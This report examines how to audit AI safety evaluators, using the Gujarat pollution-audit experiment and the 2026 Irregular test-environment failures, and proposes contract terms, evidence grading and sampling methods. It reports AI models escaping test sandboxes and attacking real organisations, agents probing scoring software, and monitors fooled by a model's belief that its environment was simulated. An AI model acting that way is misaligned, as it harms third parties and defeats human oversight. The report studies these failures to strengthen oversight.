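Much better evidence on how auditors respond to incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules limited how many factories an audit team could take on and how many years in a row a firm could audit the same factory. The regulator could also disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should usually have cost far more, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

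Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of similar size. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
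- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the usual cost of the work.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

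Towards the end, the researchers also took repeat readings at some of the factories under the old system to compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the repeat visits found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings, for all pollutants, that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

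"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors mostly reported that factories were narrowly obeying the law, whether or not they were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining the new system.

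The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of this moderate drop came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. But the researchers didn't assign those payments at random, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude.

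The regulator acted on the results. It approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. The new rules require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. They also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

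### When a government pays the evaluator

Under Gujarat's old system, companies chose and paid their own auditors. DSIT chooses and pays its evaluators itself, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired the auditor in every audit market they knew of, so DSIT's arrangement is fairly unusual.

Government payment alone may not achieve much, though. Duflo and colleagues argue that, without monitoring, auditors would have kept any extra pay or passed it back to their clients, and their reports wouldn't have improved. The standard terms of the Gray Swan contract don't provide for random repeat tests or pay linked to accuracy. If Duflo and colleagues are right, DSIT has adopted the part of the Gujarat reforms that would do least by itself. The experiment can't show whether they are right, because it didn't test the parts separately.

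Random checks would change the earlier calculation considerably. Suppose a mistake has a 5% chance of discovery. If DSIT had a second team repeat 20% of the evaluator's tests, and a repeat test found 70% of mistakes, the chance of discovery would rise to about 18%. The evaluator would then admit its mistake if being caught would lose it DSIT's future business, but still not if it would only have to pay damages.

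The direction of any bias is also harder to predict when a government pays. Gujarat's auditors reported what the factories paying them wanted, which was always a reading under the legal limit. A government might want proof that it needs a bigger testing programme, or reassurance that a model is safe to use in hospitals. Dishonesty would be harder to spot too. A cluster of readings just below the limit exposed the Gujarat auditors, but AISI doesn't approve or ban models, so its evaluators have no similar threshold to aim for.

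Randomly assigning evaluators would also be difficult. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants with standard methods. But few organisations can test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they use different methods. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may need longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's business.

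The most important difference is that the engineers in Gujarat didn't need the auditor's files, because they could go to the same factory and take their own sample from the same chimney. A second team checking an AI evaluation can't run its own tests if the developer has withdrawn the model or refuses access. It then has to rely on the first evaluator's transcripts, so an evaluator that holds the only copy controls whether anyone can check its work.

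## A shared test environment that failed: Irregular in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have had no connection to the internet. The evaluator Irregular, which had built the test environments, also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. By 18 September, all three companies had confirmed similar incidents in Irregular's tests.

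Irregular's customers in these incidents were developers, so the case can't show how a government would have handled the same failure. But the firm did win about £1.2 million of work from DSIT under the name Pattern Labs. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* gives that as Irregular's former name.

### An open connection

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises set in the simulated network of a fictional company. The models in the Anthropic and OpenAI tests were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online, and in a small number of runs a model attacked a real system. In one scenario, Irregular had unknowingly given its fictional company a name that matched a real domain.

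Some of the attacks did damage. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one of its models reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. Another model published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach hadn't noticed anything until it contacted them.

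The companies describe the cause differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and accepted that either company could have caught the fault by checking the connections beforehand. Irregular told the press it had accidentally made internet access available. But Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that, according to a person familiar with the matter, these tests were typically connected to the internet, and Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is right, there may have been no single document an auditor could have checked the settings against.

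### Who knew, and when

| Developer and model | When the test ran | Who found the problem | Who learned of it next | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | The affected parties, on unpublished dates | September |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Irregular and two of the three organisations, 27 July | 30 July |
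| Google: a Gemini model | May | Apparently Irregular | Google, in late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI: model not named | Not published | Apparently Irregular | OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Not published | Apparently Irregular | Meta, in late July | 5 August |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began and warned Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). Irregular says it had notified all the "relevant labs" by the end of the month.

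Google says that in its May tests, its model stopped in all three cases once it recognised that it had reached a real company. The transcripts should therefore have contained clear evidence of the open connection about two months before Anthropic found it, but there is no public sign that anybody read them at the time.

Google's account was the last to become public. The company confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular says it told the developers. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said it hadn't thought public disclosure necessary because the attacks caused the hacked companies no harm. Google did notify those companies, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported that it also notified the authorities.

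American agencies have since published voluntary guidance that leans towards more disclosure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued in October, recommends that developers and evaluators keep evidence, co-ordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It defines an incident by whether an AI agent took significant actions that nobody had told it to take and that compromised the operator's controls. Google's three cases would probably qualify, even though the model stopped.

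Irregular was also slow to tell the public how many customers the fault had affected. On 7 August a reporter asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers affected, and the firm declined to answer because its investigation was continuing (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Irregular later said it had already told Google about the fault by that date.

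### One fault or several

Irregular published its own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, apparently in mid-August. It wrote that every public disclosure after 30 July concerned the "same underlying issue" that Anthropic had disclosed that day, and that the issue came from a single test scenario.

That fits most of what the other developers have described. OpenAI's incident involved a fictional target whose name matched a real domain, as did one of Anthropic's. Google's three incidents came from runs of a test with the same kind of name match. Meta hasn't described its scenario, but Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same.

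Irregular's statement doesn't fit everything Anthropic found. Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different scenario, so a badly chosen name can explain only one of them. All three shared the open connection. The statement can still be literally true, because it concerns disclosures made after Anthropic's first one, and Irregular acknowledged that its post mainly covered one incident. But a customer that relied on the summary might have checked only its runs of that incident's scenario and missed the others.

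Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, became public after Irregular's post. Nobody has said which scenario it involved, but Anthropic attributes it to a misconfiguration that left a test environment built by the same partner connected to the internet. Some version of the fault may therefore have existed for about six months before anyone noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called this a problem in the "evaluation supply chain", which fits the evidence better than a single faulty scenario.

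In its summary, Irregular also misleadingly wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google apparently hadn't commented yet. Further down the post, it mentioned only "some of the relevant parties". Irregular may have kept Google's incidents secret because its contract required it to, or as a courtesy. Either way, a reader could reasonably have concluded that only the customers who had commented were involved.

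The number of victims is also uncertain. The developers' figures add up to eight organisations, excluding the January incident. The real number is probably lower, because Irregular wrote that several models had attacked the same domain.

### Who could search the logs

Anthropic could look for the problem because it had transcripts of its own tests. It used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in six of those runs. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

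Irregular similarly reports that the attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security software was little help because the log of a hacking test is full of suspicious activity that is supposed to be there.

The open connection should have been far easier to find than the attacks. An auditor could have checked for it by trying to reach an outside website from one of the test machines, or by reading the network settings, without opening any transcripts. This is a good reason for a process audit to start with the settings.

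Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Its staff found them in August while collecting evidence for METR, the non-profit evaluator that was to review the incidents. The request for an outside review helped uncover the January incident before METR had finished any work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

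Using Claude to check Claude has an obvious weakness. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. The larger search did find the incident despite this weakness, but an independent reader would be a useful safeguard.

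Anthropic also revised its interpretation of the transcripts. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to problems with the models, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped on its own. When its researchers later restarted that model from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that let them carry on with the task.

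Discovering this required the model as well as the transcripts. Google has similarly claimed that its own model stopped, but it doesn't appear to have published the transcripts or any reruns, so an outsider can't tell whether Gemini would usually stop.

OpenAI's account depended much more on the evaluator. OpenAI described the effects of the attack "based on Irregular's investigation" and relied on Irregular's statement that the fault had been fixed. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular too. Either developer may have had its own logs, particularly if the model ran on its servers, but neither has said so. Only Irregular could compare runs across all its customers.

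One customer could therefore learn about a fault found in another's test. In July, Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after Anthropic's warning and also told it about related incidents at other developers. It is unclear whether any contract required these disclosures. Irregular has since written that evaluators should share transcripts under a framework agreed in advance, which suggests that it didn't have an adequate one.

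### Irregular's repairs

Irregular says that once it knew, it promptly disabled the affected test, reviewed the relevant logs and made sure that the affected organisations were notified. It also says that it fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July and that it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's own systems.

Irregular also explained why it had missed the problem. It normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but the matching domain was little known. Its customers typically want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's seven affected runs each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so that schedule would leave little time to read long transcripts.

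Irregular has promised to read more transcripts by hand, agree the details of each test with the customer in writing, and recheck names before every run. It has also set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, and plans to publish a white paper on running such tests safely. These changes are sensible, but no outside auditor appears to have published an assessment of whether they work, and the firm described its investigation as unfinished.

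### Whether a government test was affected

There is no public evidence that the fault affected a test for any government. DSIT's known contracts with Pattern Labs ended by 16 June 2025, more than six months before the earliest known incident. That date seems to include the three-month extension that PublicTechnology described as possible for the safeguards work. DSIT bought questions and advice under the cyber contract, so AISI probably ran the cyber tests on its own machines.

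This doesn't prove that no government was affected. Irregular may have other government customers, or unpublished later contracts with DSIT. It said it had notified the relevant labs but didn't mention governments. In August it refused to discuss other customers, and there turned out to be at least one. DSIT doesn't appear to have said whether it checked its old results.

DSIT might also have found it hard to avoid the firm. When DSIT gave Pattern Labs its first contract, it claimed, as it did for Trail of Bits, that no other firm could supply the services. Four of the largest developers later used the firm too. When so many buyers depend on one evaluator, a single fault can spoil tests for all of them.

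AISI also had an incident that summer, in a test on networks it controlled. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access so they could download tools, and some of them took actions against real people and systems. AISI began the test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. On 3 August, it told OpenAI that two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model.

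AISI therefore found its problem in three days, while the problem in the January test at Anthropic went unnoticed until August. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI knew its agents were online and had a reason to watch their traffic. But it also had monitoring and logs, and didn't have to wait for a supplier to tell it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

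### The Gray Swan terms in the same case

Suppose DSIT had paid Irregular to run the faulty scenario in May 2026 on the Gray Swan terms, with the work ending on 30 June. (Its real contracts with Pattern Labs may have had other terms.)

Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until late July, so the duties to report a fault wouldn't have helped before then. DSIT's right of audit could have helped, because a simple check of the network would have revealed the open connection. DSIT could also have asked for its transcripts in May and searched them. But an official would have had to think of using either right while everything seemed to be going well.

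Anthropic warned Irregular on Monday 27 July. If, that same day, Irregular realised that a model in DSIT's test had attacked a real company, it had to report a material breach by 30 July, the day Anthropic told the public. The duty to report a suspected breach of the law might have applied sooner, but that duty may have lapsed when the contract ended.

The result is much less certain if Irregular hasn't yet checked DSIT's runs. A fault in Anthropic's test isn't a breach of DSIT's contract, and the reporting clauses don't set a deadline for finding out whether the same fault affected DSIT. If Irregular found that DSIT's machines had been online but saw no attack in the logs, it could treat the breach as too minor to report. Its duty of confidence to Anthropic might limit how much it could explain.

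Once DSIT reads Anthropic's announcement, it can act on its own. If it requests all its Government Data on 30 July, Irregular must deliver the data, probably including the transcripts, by 13 August. An auditor could also examine the network settings at Irregular's premises.

DSIT would still have no right to see other customers' transcripts, so it could check whether its own runs had gone wrong but couldn't test Irregular's claim that the trouble came from a single scenario. If Irregular had stored several customers' logs together, it might need time to separate them before giving an auditor access.

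The terms would be clearer about responsibility. The open connection would probably count as a defect, and a misunderstanding on both sides wouldn't excuse Irregular, because DSIT's mistake wouldn't have been the only cause.

### METR and the Hugging Face records

The Hugging Face incident shows how much an outsider can learn when the records survive. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the cause in Irregular's case was an open connection. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August 2026, reporting that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

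METR also concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. A report containing only the final scores couldn't have supported that conclusion. Hugging Face, the victim, recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own evidence, according to SC Media, so an investigator could compare its records with the developer's.

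METR has since signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The terms are generous but cover only one of Irregular's customers. There is no public sign that any outsider has been able to examine the OpenAI, Meta and Google runs alongside Anthropic's.

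## Contract terms and rules that would make the evidence checkable

METR could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face attack because detailed records had survived. Under published government contracts, whether such records survive depends largely on the evaluator's habits. A buyer could change this by adding a few terms before the first run. SC Media's commentary on the Irregular failures proposes a dated record of each run, notice of faults in shared systems, and a right to have old runs checked. No published government contract appears to contain all three. The other terms discussed here adapt existing practice in auditing, procurement and American state law.

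### A dated record of every run

Gray Swan must keep "full and accurate records", but the standard terms don't list what a record should contain. If a fault comes to light months later, DSIT could have thousands of transcripts and no way to tell which runs used the faulty setup. SC Media would have the evaluator make an entry for each run, with the date and:

- the version of the test environment
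- the network rules actually in force
- the systems that the model could target
- the settings of the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- a reference number for the stored evidence

Software can write most of this while the test runs, so the cost should be low for an evaluator that already tracks its software versions. The risk of leaks is also fairly low, because the entries don't contain the attacks themselves.

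The entry for network rules is the easiest to get wrong. The models on Irregular's machines were told they had no internet access when they did, and an entry copied from the test plan would have repeated the mistake. The software should try to reach an outside website at the start of each run and record whether it succeeded.

An evaluator could also leave runs out. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that every important record should include a statement of its scope, covering whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the tester excluded and why. An evaluator would then have to list its crashed runs and abandoned versions of a test, which would make selective reporting harder. Without that statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the record covers. This wouldn't stop an evaluator that is willing to lie, but the contract could require it to number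 its runs and send DSIT the count before anyone calculates a score.

### Who could have altered the record

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have changed it without being detected. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, but it works reasonably well for an evaluator's files.

| Grade | Type of evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
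| 0 | The AI agent's own account of what it did | The agent, its operator or its provider |
| 1 | Ordinary logs under the provider's control | The operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed logs, with a fingerprint that an outside witness holds | The provider, if it invents an entry before sending the fingerprint |
| 3 | Records from protected hardware that proves which software made them | Someone who defeats the hardware's protection |

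A fingerprint here is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. Every evening, an evaluator could combine the fingerprints of that day's transcripts into one code and send it to DSIT. This would cost very little, and DSIT would learn nothing about the attacks. If the evaluator edited a March transcript in November, an auditor could detect the change. If the evaluator deleted the transcript, though, the auditor could show only that the file had once existed.

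Transcripts kept on an evaluator's own servers without a witness would be grade 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade who controls the auditor and whether the auditor shares technical components, such as an AI model, with the system under audit. The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because someone seeking an undeserved good result needs to defeat only one safeguard.

They applied this to an imaginary AI agent that checks a company's invoices and calculated how often different audits would find and report four kinds of fault that the agent had missed.

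| Audit | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Duplicate invoice | Log rewritten by an operator | Secret co-operation between the two AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same AI model, ordinary logs | 6% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same AI model family, witnessed logs | 9% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| Internal team, no shared AI components, protected hardware | 52% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
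| Regulator's auditor, no shared AI components, ordinary logs | 86% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, no shared AI components, protected hardware | 86% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The fourth row matters most for a government. Even if its auditor is completely independent, the auditor may not notice that a log was rewritten, because it is reading the rewritten version.

These percentages, like the paper's others, follow from chosen values. Changing two of the assumptions can move the 6% to anywhere from 2% to 16%. The zeros depend on the assumption that ordinary logs never reveal these faults, which is probably too strict, since an operator might forget to alter a backup. The overall grade is also a rough guide, since audits with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 52% on the fault they handle worst. A contract should therefore specify the evidence required, rather than just a grade.

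Grade 2 looks like a sensible requirement for now. Grade 3 would need special hardware or a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that such proofs aren't ready for the largest models. Even grade 3 would prove only which software ran, and that software might still contain a faulty grader.

### Faults found in another customer's test

The Gray Swan terms require the firm to report its own breaches to DSIT, but it might have no duty to mention a fault it found while working for someone else. SC Media proposes that an evaluator should have to notify every customer whose runs used a materially defective configuration, tool or service, regardless of whose test revealed the defect. The notice would identify the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any traffic to outside networks, and the evidence the evaluator had reviewed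 or couldn't find.

SC Media doesn't suggest a deadline. A deadline of three working days after the evaluator discovers the defect would match the Gray Swan contract's rule on material breaches. The evaluator could send details of the affected runs later.

The word "material" would cause the same arguments here as it does in the existing contract. Agreeing on examples in advance could reduce them. The contract could define any unplanned internet connection as material, even if no model used it. A much broader duty to notify would send customers too many notices about harmless bugs.

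An evaluator that owes confidentiality to another customer whose test revealed a fault can usually describe the fault without naming anyone, but a strict clause in that customer's contract could forbid even that. DSIT should therefore ask the evaluator to promise that none of its contracts prevents it from giving notice of a fault. A large buyer would get this promise more easily than a small one.

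Notice of a fault is of limited use if the evaluator can't tell which runs it affected. SC Media would also let customers ask the evaluator to compare their past runs with the faulty configuration and report the result. This is a quick search if the evaluator has kept a good run record. Otherwise, the logs may have expired, or the staff who ran the test may not know how others had configured the environment.

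The search can still wrongly show no fault if the evaluator defines the fault too narrowly, as Irregular may have done in its summary. DSIT would need the right to run its own search, using its own description of the fault.

### How many runs to check

Some faults don't show up in a list of configurations. For example, somebody has to read the transcripts to find out that a grader sometimes counts harmful answers as refusals, and there may be too many transcripts to read them all.

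Suppose a share q of the runs is faulty and an auditor picks n runs at random. Each run is sound with probability 1 − q, so all of them are sound with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty run is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 2% of runs are faulty and the auditor reads 150, the chance is about 95%.

| Share of runs that are faulty | Runs to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
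|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If each transcript takes half an hour to read, 150 of them take 75 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. That is affordable on a £500,000 contract. But Irregular reported attacks in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and an auditor would need automated searches to find attacks that rare.

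If an auditor reads 150 runs and finds them all sound, it is unlikely that 2% or more of all the runs are faulty, though some of the unread ones may be. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only 70% of them, the chance of finding one when 2% of runs are faulty falls from 95% to 88%, and the auditor would have to read 213 runs to restore it to 95%. In a small evaluation, the chance is slightly higher than the formula suggests because the auditor never reads the same run twice. With eight faulty runs among 400, a sample of 150 has a 98% chance of including at least one.

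Sampling can't detect runs missing from the record. Suppose an evaluator carries out 1,000 runs, deletes 40 in which something went wrong, and gives the auditor a list of the other 960. The auditor could read every transcript on the list and find nothing wrong. Sampling also reveals little about whether the test was too easy, and the statistical calculations are invalid if the evaluator chooses the sample.

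The numbering and nightly fingerprints would help the auditor detect missing runs. The auditor could also compare the evaluator's count with the developer's record of requests or the cloud computing bill. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already allow. A contract could apply the same principle to missing transcripts by treating a run as faulty until the evaluator explains the gap. An evaluator missing transcripts for 40 of 1,000 runs would then start with a presumed fault rate of 4%.

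### Handing over or depositing the transcripts

Gray Swan has to hand over Government Data only if DSIT asks for it. A better clause would require the evaluator to deliver the transcripts, settings and grader within 10 working days of finishing each batch of tests. The evaluator would also have to keep its own copy until DSIT confirmed in writing that it could open the files. This would prevent many of the problems caused by deletion, insolvency and forgotten requests.

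Storing the transcripts would cost little. If a test produced 10,000 transcripts of five megabytes each, they would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Keeping them secure would cost more, because DSIT would need isolated computers and vetted staff. Each extra copy of a working attack would also increase the risk of theft.

A buyer that doesn't want to hold such material could have the evaluator deposit an encrypted copy with a third party. Software customers already use similar arrangements, known as escrow, to protect themselves if a supplier fails. DSIT could hold the key and the third party the files, so that neither could read them alone. The contract would list the events that allow DSIT to open the deposit, such as an audit, a dispute, a reported defect or the end of the contract. The evaluator shouldn't be able to veto DSIT's access in these cases.

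If nobody opens the deposited files until they are needed, they may turn out to be incomplete or unreadable. DSIT could open a few at random when the evaluator makes the deposit. In the United States, a deposit might also keep transcripts outside public-records law, as in *Forsham v. Harris*, and an agency might use a deposit for that reason.

### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor may need access to a model's internal calculations, as well as its transcripts, to learn whether the model was lying or the developer had tampered with its answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much this access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model's internal calculations each probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, with size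 standing in for the auditor's computing power.

For the first task, they built 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two categories, and used the probes to estimate how differently each classifier treated two groups. When the probe was fairly large, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap between the groups depends entirely on the classifiers' outputs.

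In the second task, which resembles a real danger for evaluators, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the final answers, the probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the amount of data or computing power. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer in between added almost nothing.

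The third task tested how well the probes detected lies by four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. More transcripts could partly make up for less access. Without access to any internal layers, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.90, while 100 transcripts and one internal layer gave 0.92. Using 3,000 transcripts and one layer gave 0.98, and further layers added very little on average.

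The lie detectors did much worse on types of lie they hadn't trained on. Even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type of lie, two of the models' probes did no better than chance, and extra access sometimes made the results worse. An auditor with full access to a model could therefore rely on such a detector and still miss an unfamiliar kind of lie.

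None of these tasks tests for dangerous capabilities, and the classifiers in the first two were tiny. Some of the published charts also show the best of 64 attempts on the test data, which may overstate how well the probes work. But the paper supports treating two kinds of check differently in contracts. An auditor mainly needs plenty of transcripts and a working grader to check a success rate, but probably needs some access to the model's internals to check whether the developer returned genuine answers. DSIT would have to negotiate that access with the developer, because most evaluators won't have it.

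### Auditors with security clearance

A contract can arrange access for cleared auditors before a dispute begins. DSIT could name several acceptable auditors, have them vetted and require the evaluator to admit any of them at short notice. DSIT should also specify what the auditors may say in public, because the Gray Swan terms would bind them to secrecy.

An outside review can be narrow even when a developer agrees to it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. The researchers still learned a great deal, but a government contract should let the auditor add questions during the review.

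The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded assessors in the American system, and suggests candidates including MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. But the centres depend on the Defense Department, so they may be less willing to criticise a test it ran.

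Brundage and colleagues describe other ways to limit leaks, such as having auditors work on the company's premises, use monitored computers, or split the audit so that each person sees only part of the material. Software can also let an evaluator test a company's model while keeping both the tests and the model private. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

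The paper's main proposal is a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of developers. Each higher level gives the auditor more time and access, which allows more confidence in the audit's conclusions.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
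| 2 | Months | Partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

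Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 unachievable for now. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

A level 2 audit would include repeating a sample of the company's own tests, and could catch a company that reported only its favourable results. The same work would help check an evaluator, but it is expensive. Gray Swan's first contract was worth roughly $160,000, so even a level 1 audit would have cost about two to four times as much as the test. A buyer with many small contracts could audit a few of them at random, without telling the evaluators in advance which ones.

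The paper's independence rules also become stricter at each level. At level 1, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. At level 2, they also wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, earn their income from a range of clients and disclose the terms of their work. At level 3, somebody other than the audited company must pay for the audit. DSIT's contract with Gray Swan meets the level 3 condition on payment but lacks the waiting period from level 2. Strict rules could shrink an already small pool of experts, because many people who know how to test advanced models have recently worked for a company that makes them.

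### The Illinois and California laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of advanced AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

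The detailed rules appear in an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The version that both chambers passed still regulated auditors' access and the reporting, retention and publication of results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), but the wording may have changed.

In the earlier version, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer can still hire a friendlier auditor the following year, a weakness Gujarat removed when it began assigning auditors at random. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including following its own published safety framework. The audit mainly covers process, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

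The auditor must receive everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict it from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing material. These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak, but they could leave the auditor with a signed report and no evidence to support it. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years, but the audit rules don't expressly require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers.

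California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors will pay an annual fee. They can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone may report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

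An earlier draft banned auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law mentions neither ban. The shortage of experts may explain the change, but the summary gives no reason for it.

The register will also cost money to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state agency estimated the cost of an earlier draft of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. Fees could cover some of this, but high fees would discourage small non-profits from registering.

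| | Illinois | California | DSIT's audit of Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
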